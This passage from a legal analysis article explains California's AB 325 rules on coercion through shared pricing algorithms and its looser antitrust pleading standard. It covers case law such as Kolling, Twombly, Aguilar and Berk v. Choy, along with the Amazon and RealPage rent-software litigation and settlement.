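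The target can be any other business, whether or not it competes with the defendant, but it can't be an end consumer. A landlord who refuses to go below the recommended rent is therefore not coercing the tenant under the clause. A chain that orders its own store managers to follow a pricing tool is probably outside the clause too, since the managers are setting the chain's prices rather than their own.

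The defendant must force the target to adopt the price or term that the algorithm recommends. It is not enough to force a business to buy the software if the business can then charge what it likes, or to force it to charge a price that somebody chose without the software. The word "coerces" also suggests that the pressure must succeed, so a threat that the target ignored may not violate the clause by itself.

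It is unclear from the text what the products must be "the same or similar" to. Under the May 2025 version, a coercing distributor also had to intend that two or more businesses would use the tool to price the same or similar products, so the comparison is most likely between the products that different users price with the tool. If a hotel and a parking garage used the same tool, pressuring the garage would probably fall outside the clause unless other garages used it too. "In the jurisdiction of this state" most naturally refers to where the coerced business sells, so a Texas vendor that coerces a motel in Fresno is covered.

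The coercion clause does not mention market power or a price increase. A defendant could argue that it still requires an agreement, because the whole Cartwright Act is about joint action. But that argument may not help much, because California courts have long held that a firm can create the necessary combination by coercing someone into it.

### Kolling v. Dow Jones

The main California authority is *Kolling v. Dow Jones & Co.* (1982), an appellate opinion by Governor Newsom's father. It upheld a jury verdict against the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had pressed its distributors not to sell the paper above the cover price. Herman Overdevest raised his prices, then reluctantly lowered them after a company representative warned him. Another distributor did the same after the company told him he might otherwise lose an airport newsstand's business. Ralph Marston, in Sacramento,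 gave no assurance that he would comply. The company sent him a termination notice, then withdrew it after reconsidering whether it was legal. An internal memorandum read, "Obviously, the price situation would play no part in our conversation with Marston". Walter Kolling lost his San Francisco distributorship at the start of 1975. The jury awarded him about $103,000, and about $62,000 to the man who had agreed to buy his business.

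Dow Jones argued that it had nobody to conspire with, since a company cannot conspire with itself or its own agents. Justice Newsom held that a "single trader" who pressures dealers into following its resale prices forms an unlawful combination with them, whether or not there is a monopoly or conspiracy. Dealers who give in unwillingly still count as the second party. By the same reasoning, a pricing software vendor and one coerced customer could form an unlawful combination, even if no two customers had any understanding with each other.

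The opinion also protects much hard bargaining. A supplier may suggest prices and try to persuade dealers to adopt them. It may even announce a pricing policy and refuse to sell to anyone who does not follow it. It goes too far when it takes "affirmative action" to obtain compliance that the dealers would not have given freely. It weighed heavily against Dow Jones that the distributorships were valuable and that the company could cancel or shrink them without cause. Given that imbalance, Newsom described its suggestions as "thinly disguised and threatening commands".

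*Kolling* concerned a price ceiling, and its treatment of ceilings is now dated. In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled one of the federal decisions cited in support of that treatment, and federal courts now judge ceilings that suppliers impose on dealers under the rule of reason. The opinion's account of coercion, however, still appears in California's jury instructions. Section 16729(b) has no exception for pressure to charge less, so a business that forces another to cut its price to the recommended level could also violate it.

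### The jury instruction and the Senate analysis

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3408. Vertical Restraints* (2023), a model instruction for antitrust juries, defines coercion as conduct that interferes with a reseller's freedom to sell according to its own judgment. It lists four factors that jurors may consider:

- whether the defendant penalized the reseller, or threatened to, for not following its suggestions;
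- whether it made an important benefit depend on following them, or threatened to;
- whether the reseller needed approval before doing anything else;
- the relative bargaining power of the two.

The Senate Judiciary Committee used a broader test in its July 2025 analysis, writing that coercion arises when someone imposes negative consequences for failing to accept the desired price or term. Its examples were a financial penalty, the loss of a financial benefit, hiding a business's listings or placing them lower, and adjusting the algorithm to work against the business. The committee cited *Kolling* but misquoted it, writing that distributors "voluntarily" adhere to the restraints where Newsom had written "involuntarily". The committee's examples make clear that it understood the rule despite this error.

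These sources conflict over refusals to deal. Losing access to a tool is plainly a negative consequence for a business that depends on it, yet under *Kolling* and the jury instruction, a one-sided decision to stop dealing with someone is not coercion. The instruction also allows jurors to treat a threat to stop doing business as coercion. One way to reconcile these rules is to let a vendor announce its terms and drop customers who don't meet them, but not use the threat of dropping them to bargain over particular prices. Courts will probably start from *Kolling*, since the committee relied on it and the Legislature chose a word that already had a meaning in California antitrust law. Even then, a policy of dropping customers who don't charge the recommended price would not be safe, because if the vendor writes it into a contract, each customer has agreed to charge that price, and a plaintiff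 can challenge the agreement under section 16729(a) or the older provisions.

### Is coercion an antitrust concept?

*Kolling* contradicts the business coalition's objection that coercion "is not an antitrust concept". Justice Newsom wrote that "the crucial question in the case" was whether Dow Jones had coerced its distributors, and he cited federal antitrust decisions going back to 1960 in answering it. The Judicial Council has had a jury instruction on coercion since 2003.

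The opponents had a stronger argument when they added that they knew of no case in which an algorithm's developer had forced anyone to accept its prices. Dow Jones controlled a newspaper that its distributors could not get elsewhere, whereas many customers of a software vendor can cancel and buy a competing product. Coercion was only a way of proving a combination in *Kolling*, but it is an element of a separate violation under section 16729(b). No court has settled whether a plaintiff suing under that section must also show an unreasonable restraint of trade. In *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis warned of uncertainty over coercive uses of pricing software.

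### Marketplaces, franchises, overrides and discounts

Suppose an online marketplace gives its sellers a tool that reads competing sellers' prices and recommends $40 for a lamp. One seller lists the lamp at $36, and the marketplace moves the listing from the first page of results to the fourth. This is probably a violation, and it is very close to the committee's own example. The marketplace's need to rank listings somehow does not explain why it demoted a lamp priced below the recommendation. That need would be a good defense if the seller had asked for $44, because a sensible ranking would reflect shoppers' preference for cheaper lamps.

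A franchisor that requires its franchisees to install a pricing tool has forced them to adopt the tool, not the price. If they can ignore its recommendations without penalty, the franchisor has not violated the clause. If it can terminate those who depart from the recommended price, the case looks much like *Kolling*, especially where the franchisee has put its savings into the outlet. The franchisor may argue that the franchisee accepted these terms when it signed, but a willing signature is evidence of an agreement. (Franchisors also come up in the gas station suit discussed later.)

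A vendor that makes overrides laborious is harder to judge. Asking a customer to type a short reason is a nuisance but may catch mistakes. If a hotel reprices 40 rooms a day and each override takes six minutes, however, rejecting all of the recommendations takes four hours. Requiring the vendor's approval is worse, because approval is one of the four factors in the jury instruction. But a property owner that tells its own staff to get permission before overriding, as can happen with rent software, is controlling its own prices and has not coerced anyone else.

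Whether a discount for accepting recommendations is coercive depends on its size. In the two-seller market described earlier, a seller whose rival charges $40 earns an extra $112.50 a week by charging $32.50. A discount of $10 a week on the vendor's fee for accepting the recommended $40 would not change that seller's decision, but a discount of $200 would. The vendor could create the same $200 difference by charging a penalty for refusing, so the label should not matter much. A court would need some baseline for comparison, such as what customers paid before the offer. The bill's sponsors told the committee that vendors may use promotions or market research as incentives that are hard to refuse. Even a discount too small to coerce anyone could help prove an agreement, since the customer is taking money in return for charging a particular price.

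Coercion probably begins when the vendor itself makes rejecting the price burdensome enough that a business gives up its own judgment. A vendor that explains its recommendation, repeats it every morning and shows the customer what last month's overrides cost is still only persuading.

### California's suit against Amazon

California's suit against Amazon raises similar questions about pressure, but it is not an AB 325 case. The state sued in September 2022 (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026), more than three years before section 16729(b) took effect. The claims the judge discussed in August 2026 rest on the Cartwright Act's general ban on contracts and combinations in restraint of trade.

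The state alleges that Amazon penalizes independent sellers who offer lower prices on other sites. A seller may lose the "buy box", the part of a product page where shoppers buy the item. In February 2026, the Attorney General asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the conduct before trial. The request was based on a further allegation, that Amazon had pressed brands such as Levi Strauss and Hanesbrands to get Walmart and Target to raise their prices. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Alleged Price-Fixing Targets Walmart, Home Depot* (2026) reported that the unsealed filing also named Home Depot and the pet-supply retailer Chewy. The California Attorney General's *Naming Names* (2026) quotes one writer who promised to help Amazon "hunt the disrupters in the market" and another who proposed to stop supplying a competing store unless its price was fixed by the end of the week. Amazon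 replied that the state was distorting a few emails involving four vendors, out of nearly a million vendor communications.

At a March hearing, Judge Ethan Schulman asked why he was hearing about events from 2019 to 2021 "so late", according to HeySoCal's *State AG releases evidence in Amazon price fixing case* (2026). He refused the injunction at the end of August. The Expert Institute reports that most of the evidence dated from 2019 to 2022, with one exhibit from 2023 and nothing later. Schulman found no substantial showing that the conduct was continuing or likely to recur. He faulted the state for not seeking newer evidence and was concerned that drafting an order so late would disrupt preparations for trial.

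He did not find that Amazon had acted lawfully. He rejected its argument that the complaint could not support an injunction, pointing to the state's allegations about agreements with wholesale suppliers. But he also criticized the state for still calling the conduct per se illegal after he had ruled that the rule of reason applied. A defendant sued under section 16729(b) will ask for the rule of reason too, and the plaintiff will answer that the clause prohibits coercion without reference to reasonableness. The trial was due to begin on January 19, 2027, but Schulman has since called a January start unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

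The alleged facts would fit section 16729(b) awkwardly even if they had happened in 2026. The section covers pressure to adopt a price that a shared algorithm recommended, but the alleged pressure on sellers was to match their own Amazon prices elsewhere. If Amazon's staff relied on a program that nobody else used, it was not a common pricing algorithm. Levi Strauss, one of the brands allegedly pressured, does not set Walmart's prices, so the state would also have to show that someone coerced Walmart, or that pressure passed along through a supplier counts.

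### AB 1776 and conduct by a single firm

The Amazon case also exposed a gap in the Cartwright Act. The California Supreme Court held in 1988 that the Act did not cover monopolization by a single firm, as National Law Review's *Pre-Merger Activities Don’t Give Rise To Cartwright Act Violation* (2013) explains. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *AELP Applauds CA Assembly for Passing COMPETE Act*, Amazon used this gap to argue that the Act did not cover its conduct. AB 1776, which Aguiar-Curry also wrote, closes part of that gap.

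Earlier versions of the bill would have banned restraints of trade by a single firm, even without monopolization, and let private parties sue. A marketplace that used its own private program to pressure sellers might have violated that ban even without an agreement or a common pricing algorithm. The Senate removed both provisions, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Enacts COMPETE Act* (2026), and the Assembly accepted the changes on August 30, 60 to 16. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reported that the signing was a "hollow victory" for some of the bill's biggest supporters.

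AB 1776, reproduced as enacted in GovBuddy's *AB 1776* (2026), covers monopolizing, attempting to monopolize and maintaining a monopoly, along with the equivalent conduct by dominant buyers. It exempts independently owned California businesses with at most 100 employees and average annual receipts of $10 million or less. AB 325 has no such exemption. AB 1776 also requires proof of substantial market power, which section 16729(b) does not mention. A small software vendor that coerced one motel into charging its recommended rate would therefore face little risk under AB 1776, but the motel itself could sue the vendor under section 16729(b) and, if it won, recover three times its loss.

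## What an antitrust complaint must now allege

People who suspect competitors of fixing prices usually have to sue before they have seen the competitors' emails, contracts or pricing records. They get those in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A defendant can try to end the case before then by arguing that the complaint alleges too little. California lawyers call this challenge a demurrer, and federal courts call it a motion to dismiss. Section 16756.1, the other section AB 325 added, changes the pleading standard, the test a judge applies to that argument.

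### The text and reach of section 16756.1

Under California Business and Professions Code section 16756.1, a complaint is sufficient if its factual allegations show that an agreement to restrain trade "is plausible". It need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action".

The section does not mention algorithms. It applies to a complaint for "any violation of this chapter", meaning the Cartwright Act. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith (2026) conclude in *AB 325 and SB 763* that the section covers every collusion claim under the Act. If roofing contractors take turns submitting the winning bid for school repairs, the school district can rely on the new standard even though nobody used pricing software.

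The section is less suited to claims that don't depend on an agreement. Under a literal reading, a complaint about coercion would be sufficient once it made an agreement plausible, even if it described no coercion. A court is unlikely to accept that. Paul, Weiss reads the section as applying to violations that require an agreement, so a motel suing a vendor under section 16729(b) would still have to allege what the vendor threatened or did. A plaintiff seeking damages must still allege an injury.

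The new standard probably helps some plaintiffs who sued before 2026. Alston & Bird's *California’s AB 325 Prohibits Shared Pricing Algorithms and Eases Antitrust Pleading Standards* (2025) relies on *Tapia v. Superior Court*, a 1991 California Supreme Court decision that a law about the conduct of trials can govern later proceedings in a case about earlier events. On that reasoning, a judge who hears a demurrer in 2026 should apply section 16756.1 to a complaint filed in 2024. The reasoning does not extend to the prohibitions in section 16729, because they regulate business conduct, not court proceedings.

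### Twombly and plus factors

The federal standard comes from *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Telephone and internet customers had sued the regional companies that emerged from the breakup of AT&T. Congress had opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, but the companies mostly stayed out of one another's territories, and all of them resisted newcomers in their own. The customers alleged that the companies had agreed to act this way, and quoted one chief executive's remark that entering a neighbor's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right.

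The Court ordered the case dismissed by seven votes to two. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and former monopolists might well stay in their own territories and expect their neighbors to do the same. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) quotes the opinion as requiring a plaintiff to place parallel conduct in a context that "raises a suggestion of a preceding agreement"; conduct that "could just as well be independent action" is not enough. The justices also worried that the cost of discovery would push defendants to settle weak cases.

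Plaintiffs supply that context with plus factors. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered such factors in 2015 in *Musical Instruments*, a case with the same hub-and-spoke structure as many software suits. Guitar buyers alleged that Guitar Center, a large retail chain, had pressed manufacturers such as Fender and Yamaha to set minimum advertised prices, and that the manufacturers had agreed with one another to do so. The plus factors they alleged included a shared motive, conduct against each manufacturer's own interest, trade association meetings, and rising prices while sales fell.

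The appeals court upheld the dismissal of this claim. It reasoned that each manufacturer had its own reason to please an important customer, that attending a trade meeting provides only an opportunity to conspire, and that the manufacturers had adopted their policies over several years instead of all at once. A plus factor has to be something competitors would be much less likely to do if each were deciding alone.

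Lawyers disagree about how much *Twombly* requires a complaint to allege. Morgan Lewis wrote that a federal plaintiff must generally allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent action, and Paul, Weiss gives a similar account. That standard is stricter than the one in the opinion. The justices used that language to describe summary judgment, a later stage, and said a complaint needs only enough facts to create a reasonable expectation that discovery will turn up evidence of an agreement. But the Ninth Circuit moved closer to the stricter standard in *Century Aluminum*, a 2013 securities case. It held that when an innocent explanation fits the allegations as well as a guilty one, the plaintiff must allege something more, such as facts tending to exclude the innocent one.

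### California's ordinary rule

A California judge ruling on a demurrer assumes that the properly pleaded facts are true, a rule the Santa Barbara Superior Court recited in a case about Kroger's advertising. The judge must also accept reasonable inferences from those facts, and state law requires a liberal reading of the complaint. The Senate committee contrasted this with federal practice, in which the judge examines whether the alleged facts are plausible.

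The federal and California standards differ less than the committee suggested. Judges in both systems assume that the alleged facts are true and disregard bare conclusions such as "the defendants conspired". The main difference is how strongly the facts must point to an agreement. A federal judge may dismiss the case if an innocent explanation is equally good, while a California judge is supposed to let it continue if an agreement is one reasonable inference.

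The Cartwright Act already had a lenient pleading rule. Under *Business and Professions Code section 16756*, a complaint may state the purpose or effects of a combination and the defendant's part in it, without saying "how, when and where it was created". Even so, some California appellate courts have required specific facts about the conspiracy, and the state's judges often consult federal cases when they apply the Act. According to the Senate committee, legislators wanted to stop judges from adopting the federal plus-factor requirement when they consult those cases.

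### Whether AB 325 lowers the standard

Most law firms told clients that AB 325 lowers the pleading standard, while the Senate committee wrote that it "clarifies" the standard. Wilson Sonsini used "lowers" in the title of its client alert and "clarifies" in the text.

Views of section 16756.1 differ partly because people compare it with different standards. It is plainly more lenient than the strict reading of *Twombly* and than the California decisions that demanded detail about the conspiracy. According to Alston & Bird, the Assembly Judiciary Committee described it as a rejection of the federal standard. But it adds little to the ordinary rule on demurrers. If a judge already applied that rule, the plaintiff mainly gains a clear text to cite when defendants bring up federal cases.

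A defendant could argue that the new section makes pleading harder, because "plausible" is the key word in *Twombly* and the older California rule doesn't use it. The plaintiff would answer that the Legislature wrote "it is sufficient", which describes what is enough without making it the minimum. On that view, a complaint that satisfies the older section 16756 could survive without meeting the new test. The Senate committee's analysis helps the defendant, because the committee wrote that the bill "still affirms a plaintiff's need" to make an agreement plausible and relied on that need to answer fears of frivolous suits. Courts will probably treat plausibility as a minimum.

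Courts should not give "plausible" its strictest federal meaning, because AB 325 also says that a complaint need not allege facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action. The most natural reading is that a complaint is sufficient if a reasonable person could infer an agreement from the facts, even if they could just as easily infer that the companies acted independently.

Morgan Lewis asks whether California courts might still require a complaint to allege more than parallel conduct, so that a conspiracy is plausible and "not merely possible". They probably will. Competitors' prices often rise together, and if that alone made an agreement plausible, almost any industry with rising costs could face a conspiracy suit. The bill's history also suggests that courts will require more, because a judge who allowed every complaint about shared software and similar prices to proceed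 would restore part of the presumption that the Legislature removed in March 2025.

### Five landlords and one pricing tool

Suppose five landlords own most of the large apartment buildings in a California city. Between January and November they all subscribe to the same rent-setting tool, and over the following year their rents rise together by about 8 percent. A tenant sues all five, though she knows of no meeting, call or message between them.

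A federal judge would almost certainly dismiss this complaint. A landlord may subscribe because the tool saves work, or because a rival seems to be doing well with it. Eleven months is less time than the guitar manufacturers took, but it is still long enough for each landlord to watch and copy the others. Rents across a city also rise together when a large employer moves in.

In a California court, the landlords cannot win just because the tenant has not ruled out the new employer as an explanation. They can still argue that she has alleged nothing to suggest that any landlord knew or cared what the others were doing. This is the better argument on these bare facts, but a judge who took a generous view of the near-simultaneous subscriptions could reject it.

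Suppose she also alleges that all five landlords send the vendor their actual rents and vacancies each night, and that the vendor uses the combined figures to advise each of them. Pooling nonpublic data is some evidence of an agreement. An innocent explanation is that each landlord wanted better estimates of demand and trusted the vendor to keep its figures confidential. If the two explanations seem equally plausible, a federal judge who follows the strict reading will dismiss the case, but a California judge should not.

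Finally, suppose a former salesman tells her that the vendor showed each landlord a list of the others who had joined and promised that they would all follow the recommendations. This is evidence of the rim and should be enough in either court.

| What the tenant alleges | Federal court | California court |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool within a year, and rents that rise together | Almost certainly dismissed | Probably dismissed |
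| The same, plus pooled nonpublic data | Could go either way | Probably proceeds |
| The same, plus the vendor's promise about the others | Probably proceeds | Almost certainly proceeds |

Section 16756.1 makes the most difference to complaints that contain a suspicious fact with an innocent explanation. Its effect also depends on who can find such facts without discovery. A tenant may learn from a vendor's marketing that the vendor pools data, but she is unlikely to see the sales presentation unless somebody leaks it.

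### Summary judgment under Aguilar

A plaintiff who survives a demurrer must still survive summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence and decides whether the case needs a trial. *Aguilar*, the 2001 gasoline case, still governs that stage. The oil companies had answered Theresa Aguilar's complaint and moved for summary judgment after discovery, so the court ruled on her evidence, not her pleading. By then the parties had taken more than 100 depositions and produced about 500,000 pages of documents.

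Mosk's procedure requires the defendants to go first and present evidence, whereas federal law lets them simply point out that the plaintiff has none. The oil companies submitted sworn statements from the managers who had decided capacity, production and prices. These described quite different strategies. Chevron wanted to become the world's largest producer of the new gasoline, while Union Oil took a more passive approach and eventually left the market.

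The burden then moves to the plaintiff, whose evidence must allow a reasonable jury to find that a conspiracy was more likely than not. Evidence that is equally consistent with lawful competition fails this test. Mosk concluded that the plaintiff must therefore offer evidence that "tends to exclude" independent action, though the evidence need not rule it out completely. He took this requirement from *Matsushita*, a 1986 U.S. Supreme Court decision, and defended it by arguing that a looser rule would discourage the vigorous competition that antitrust law protects. He accepted that conspirators work in secret and that plaintiffs must often rely on inference, but the inference must still make a conspiracy the more likely explanation. If it does, the case goes to trial even when the defendants have contrary evidence.

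An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two stages can be. Suppose that landlords have an agreement in one out of every five cities where they behave as the tenant first described, so the odds of an agreement are 1 to 4. Evidence that is equally common with and without an agreement, such as rents that follow local wages, doesn't change those odds. If discovery produces a kind of email that is three times as common with an agreement as without one, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent, and she still loses under *Aguilar*. An email that is six times as common raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60 percent, and she gets her trial. Judges don't calculate this way, but a useful plus factor is likewise much more common among conspirators than among businesses that decide alone.

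AB 325 appears to leave all of this intact. Section 16756.1 governs what "a complaint" must contain, and its opening words, "Notwithstanding any other law", do not extend it to evidence. The Legislature did not amend the summary judgment statute that Mosk was interpreting. It described the requirement of facts tending to exclude independent action in nearly the same words he used, but removed it only for complaints. A plaintiff could argue that the Legislature meant to reject the requirement at every stage, but the text gives little support for that reading.

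A complaint alleging what Aguilar later presented as evidence, including shared consultants, an exchange of price and output data, and a motive to keep prices high, would have a good chance of surviving a demurrer today. The same evidence would still lose at summary judgment. The easier pleading standard gives such plaintiffs a chance to look for stronger evidence in discovery, and it gives defendants a reason to settle before paying for that discovery.

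### The state standard in federal court

Many of the largest cases will be in federal court. A 2005 federal statute generally lets defendants move a class action there if it has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake, and at least one class member and one defendant come from different states. The statute has exceptions for mainly local disputes, which might keep the five landlords and their tenants in a California court. But a plaintiff who adds a Sherman Act claim has to be in federal court, because state courts cannot hear those claims.

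Federal judges apply state law to the substance of a state claim but follow federal procedure. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Twombly*, requires a "short and plain statement" showing why the plaintiff is entitled to relief. If Rule 8 governs, the tenant's Cartwright Act claim has to meet the federal standard despite section 16756.1. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (January 13, 2026) called it an open question whether Rule 8 governs.

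A week later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case that makes the answer clearer. Harold Berk had sued a Delaware doctor in federal court over the treatment of his broken ankle. The trial court dismissed the case because he had not filed an expert's affidavit, which Delaware requires in malpractice suits. The justices all agreed that he did not need one. Justice Barrett wrote for eight of them that the Delaware law conflicts with Rule 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Procedure at the Supreme Court* (2026). Justice Jackson reached the same result through other federal rules.

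The U.S. Supreme Court's method in *Berk v. Choy* matters more here than the affidavit. A judge must first ask whether a federal rule "answers the disputed question". If one does, it governs, unless it goes beyond what Congress allowed the courts to regulate. This test comes from *Shady Grove*, a 2010 case in which a medical practice sued Allstate for interest on late insurance payments. New York did not allow class actions for that kind of penalty, but the justices let this one go ahead in federal court because the federal class action rule allowed it.

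In both cases the state law was stricter than the federal rule, so displacing it helped the plaintiff. Section 16756.1 is more lenient than the federal rule, or at least no stricter, so defendants would be invoking Rule 8 here. Plaintiffs can use this difference to argue that Rule 8 does not displace the section. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That State Expert-Affidavit Requirements For Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026) quotes Barrett's statement that Rule 8 "sets a ceiling" on what plaintiffs must provide, and a state law that requires less does not obviously conflict with that ceiling.

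But Rule 8 also sets a minimum. A complaint must show that the plaintiff is entitled to relief, and the telephone customers lost in *Twombly* because theirs did not. Rule 8 already determines how many facts a complaint needs, so a federal judge will probably apply it and disregard section 16756.1.

Before *Berk*, Alston & Bird had pointed to a possible way around this. An Ohio federal court had acknowledged that federal judges may apply a state procedural rule if it reflects an important state policy or discourages parties from shopping for a favorable court. California's standard could qualify on both grounds. But Barrett's opinion leaves little room for this exception when a federal rule covers the same question. The Congressional Research Service explains that a federal rule can displace even substantive state law, as long as the federal rule is procedural.

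In federal court, California law would still decide what counts as an unlawful agreement, including the combinations that a supplier creates by coercing its dealers under *Kolling*. A judge who reads *Twombly* to require only that a complaint reasonably suggest an agreement would often reach the same result under either standard. The standards conflict most when a judge requires plaintiffs to exclude innocent explanations.

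No reported decision appears to have applied section 16756.1 yet. The suit over gas station prices could produce one; ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* discusses it alongside the new standard. Until a court rules, plaintiffs with borderline complaints have good reason to sue in state court under the Cartwright Act alone, and defendants have good reason to try to move those cases out of state court.

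## RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Lawsuits over the software did more than any others to prompt AB 325. The U.S. Justice Department and a group of states including California sued RealPage in a North Carolina federal court on August 23, 2024, and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Their case gives an unusually detailed account of a shared pricing tool, but much of that account is allegation. RealPage and most of the six landlords have settled with the Justice Department, and no court has decided whether RealPage or any of the landlords broke the law.

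### How the software set a rent

RealPage offers three products, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the federal settlement. Two of them, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew confidential records directly from the programs landlords use to run their buildings. These records covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and projected occupancy. Users of the third, Lease Rent Options, entered the data themselves, sometimes including confidential information.

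AI Revenue Management prices each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building) and then the individual units. One of its models predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply. Two others predict whether a tenant whose lease is ending will renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and one after. The software combines such predictions with a target number of leases and a curve showing how demand changes with rent.

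In a hypothetical example, a building has two empty two-bedroom apartments and ten more whose leases end soon. The software predicts that six of the ten tenants will stay, which leaves six apartments to fill, including the two that are already empty. It forecasts enough demand for nine leases at the current rent of $2,400, and one fewer for each $50 increase. It therefore recommends $2,550, the highest rent at which all six apartments should fill.

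Other landlords' data could affect this result because RealPage trained its models on that data and used it to work out the range of rents in the local market. If a building had less than two years of its own records, the software could also use records from another building.

The software then applied "guardrails", rules that could override the calculation. The government alleges that these tended to push rents up. Suppose rents for similar apartments nearby ran from $2,300 to $2,700. If the calculation gave $2,200 in a slump, the software would recommend $2,300, but if it gave $2,800 in a boom, the software could recommend $2,800. The government called the lower limit a "hard floor" and the upper limit a "soft ceiling". Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy.

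Lowering the target number of leases also raises the rent. With a target of five leases instead of six, the software in the example would recommend $2,600. The landlord would then collect $13,000 a month from new leases instead of $15,300, so it would need a reason to hold back the sixth apartment. It might hope to rent it for more later, or it might know that its rivals were holding back apartments too.

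A landlord could accept or reject the recommendation, or turn on "auto-accept", which applied any recommendation within set limits. RealPage's pricing advisers helped customers with their settings and discussed prices with them. The complaint alleges that a property manager had to give a business reason for overriding a recommendation, and that an adviser who disagreed could go to the manager's superiors. It also alleges that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

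### The allegations and RealPage's defense

The government made two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act: that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data, and that they had unlawfully agreed to use the software in a way that aligned their prices. It also claimed, under the federal monopolization statute, that RealPage's store of confidential data kept out vendors that did not collect such data.

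For both Section 1 claims, the government relied on each landlord's separate agreement with RealPage and argued that these agreements together harmed renters. Neither claim requires proof that landlords promised one another to charge a particular rent. The government also alleged that everyone involved knew what the software was designed to do, since both RealPage and landlords used a phrase about a rising tide lifting all ships. That knowledge could help prove an understanding among the landlords themselves, the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

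Renters have brought a separate class action in Tennessee, where Judge Waverly Crenshaw considered more directly whether the landlords had agreed with one another. In December 2023 he let the renters' main claim proceed. He found that the best evidence of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its confidential data knowing that competitors would do the same. But he refused to treat the alleged scheme as per se illegal and said he would apply the rule of reason.

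RealPage denies wrongdoing and says customers were free to decline its recommendations. That is a good answer to the claim that they had agreed to charge the recommended rents, but a weaker answer to the claim about sharing data, because a landlord that rejects every recommendation has still supplied information that helps set its rivals' rents.

The company also says its software sometimes recommended lower rents. This proves little by itself, because any tool that never did so would leave apartments empty in a slump. In the example, the software would cut the rent from $2,550 to $2,300 in a slump, but that is still $100 more than it would have been without the floor. RealPage's argument that the software helped keep apartments occupied helps its case more, because a cartel normally has to sell less to charge more. If buildings with the software were fuller than they would otherwise have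 been, that would count against the government's theory.

RealPage has defended its past use of nonpublic data by stressing that it was "aggregated and anonymized", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Anonymity makes it harder for one landlord to detect another's discounts, but the pooled figures can still influence what both charge.

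RealPage also pointed out that the Justice Department had studied its products in 2017, when it cleared the company's purchase of Lease Rent Options, and had not objected to them (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*). The department could clear the merger without approving how the products work, but its review does suggest that RealPage was not hiding them from the government.

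In February 2025, RealPage argued that the complaint failed to show market power, according to Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. REALPAGE, INC*. This may have been its best legal argument. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendants had enough power in a particular market to harm competition there, and rental markets are local. RealPage settled with the federal government before a trial could test the argument.

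### What the federal settlement changes

RealPage and the Justice Department filed their settlement on November 24, 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and will pay no fine to the federal government. A judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate rules for running the software on a particular building and for training the software's models.

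The software may no longer price a building using nonpublic data that RealPage holds about other owners' properties, with two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's records, but only from a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before September 30, 2024, but it may not conduct new ones for use in its pricing products.

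RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' nonpublic data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. It may use rent figures only for the model that predicts renewals after the landlord has approved an offer. The three existing models may distinguish between states but not cities, and any new model trained on such data must be national. Data from a one-year lease signed in Fresno in March 2026 could therefore help train an existing model from about spring 2027, but the model could use only the lease's state, not its city.

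The settlement also changes specific features.

| Feature | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Price floor and ceiling | Users must be able to let recommendations go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Limit on daily price changes | The same percentage up and down, chosen by the user |
| Auto-accept | Users must set their own limits |
| Target number of leases | RealPage may not reduce it, except by rounding |
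| Price increase at target occupancy | Based only on the building's own information |
| Overrides | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede them |
| Incentives | RealPage may not reward users for accepting, or its own staff for persuading them |

If the landlord in the example lets recommendations go 5 percent above the $2,700 ceiling, to $2,835, it must also be able to let them go 5 percent below the $2,300 floor, to $2,185. The software could then recommend $2,200 in the slump. The judgment gives landlords this option but does not clearly require them to use it.

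Pricing advisers may no longer share other owners' confidential data, and RealPage may not host discussions of pricing strategies at its user meetings. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Justice Department may extend that term by up to 18 months. The department may also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

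The American Antitrust Institute, a research group that favors stronger enforcement, questioned whether these terms go far enough. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), it asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules and how much competitor data landlords could still enter themselves.

The first concern is partly justified. RealPage is not allowed to give competing landlords in the same metropolitan area an identical artificial demand curve, and users set more of their own limits. But competing landlords can still run the same formula on the same public rents.

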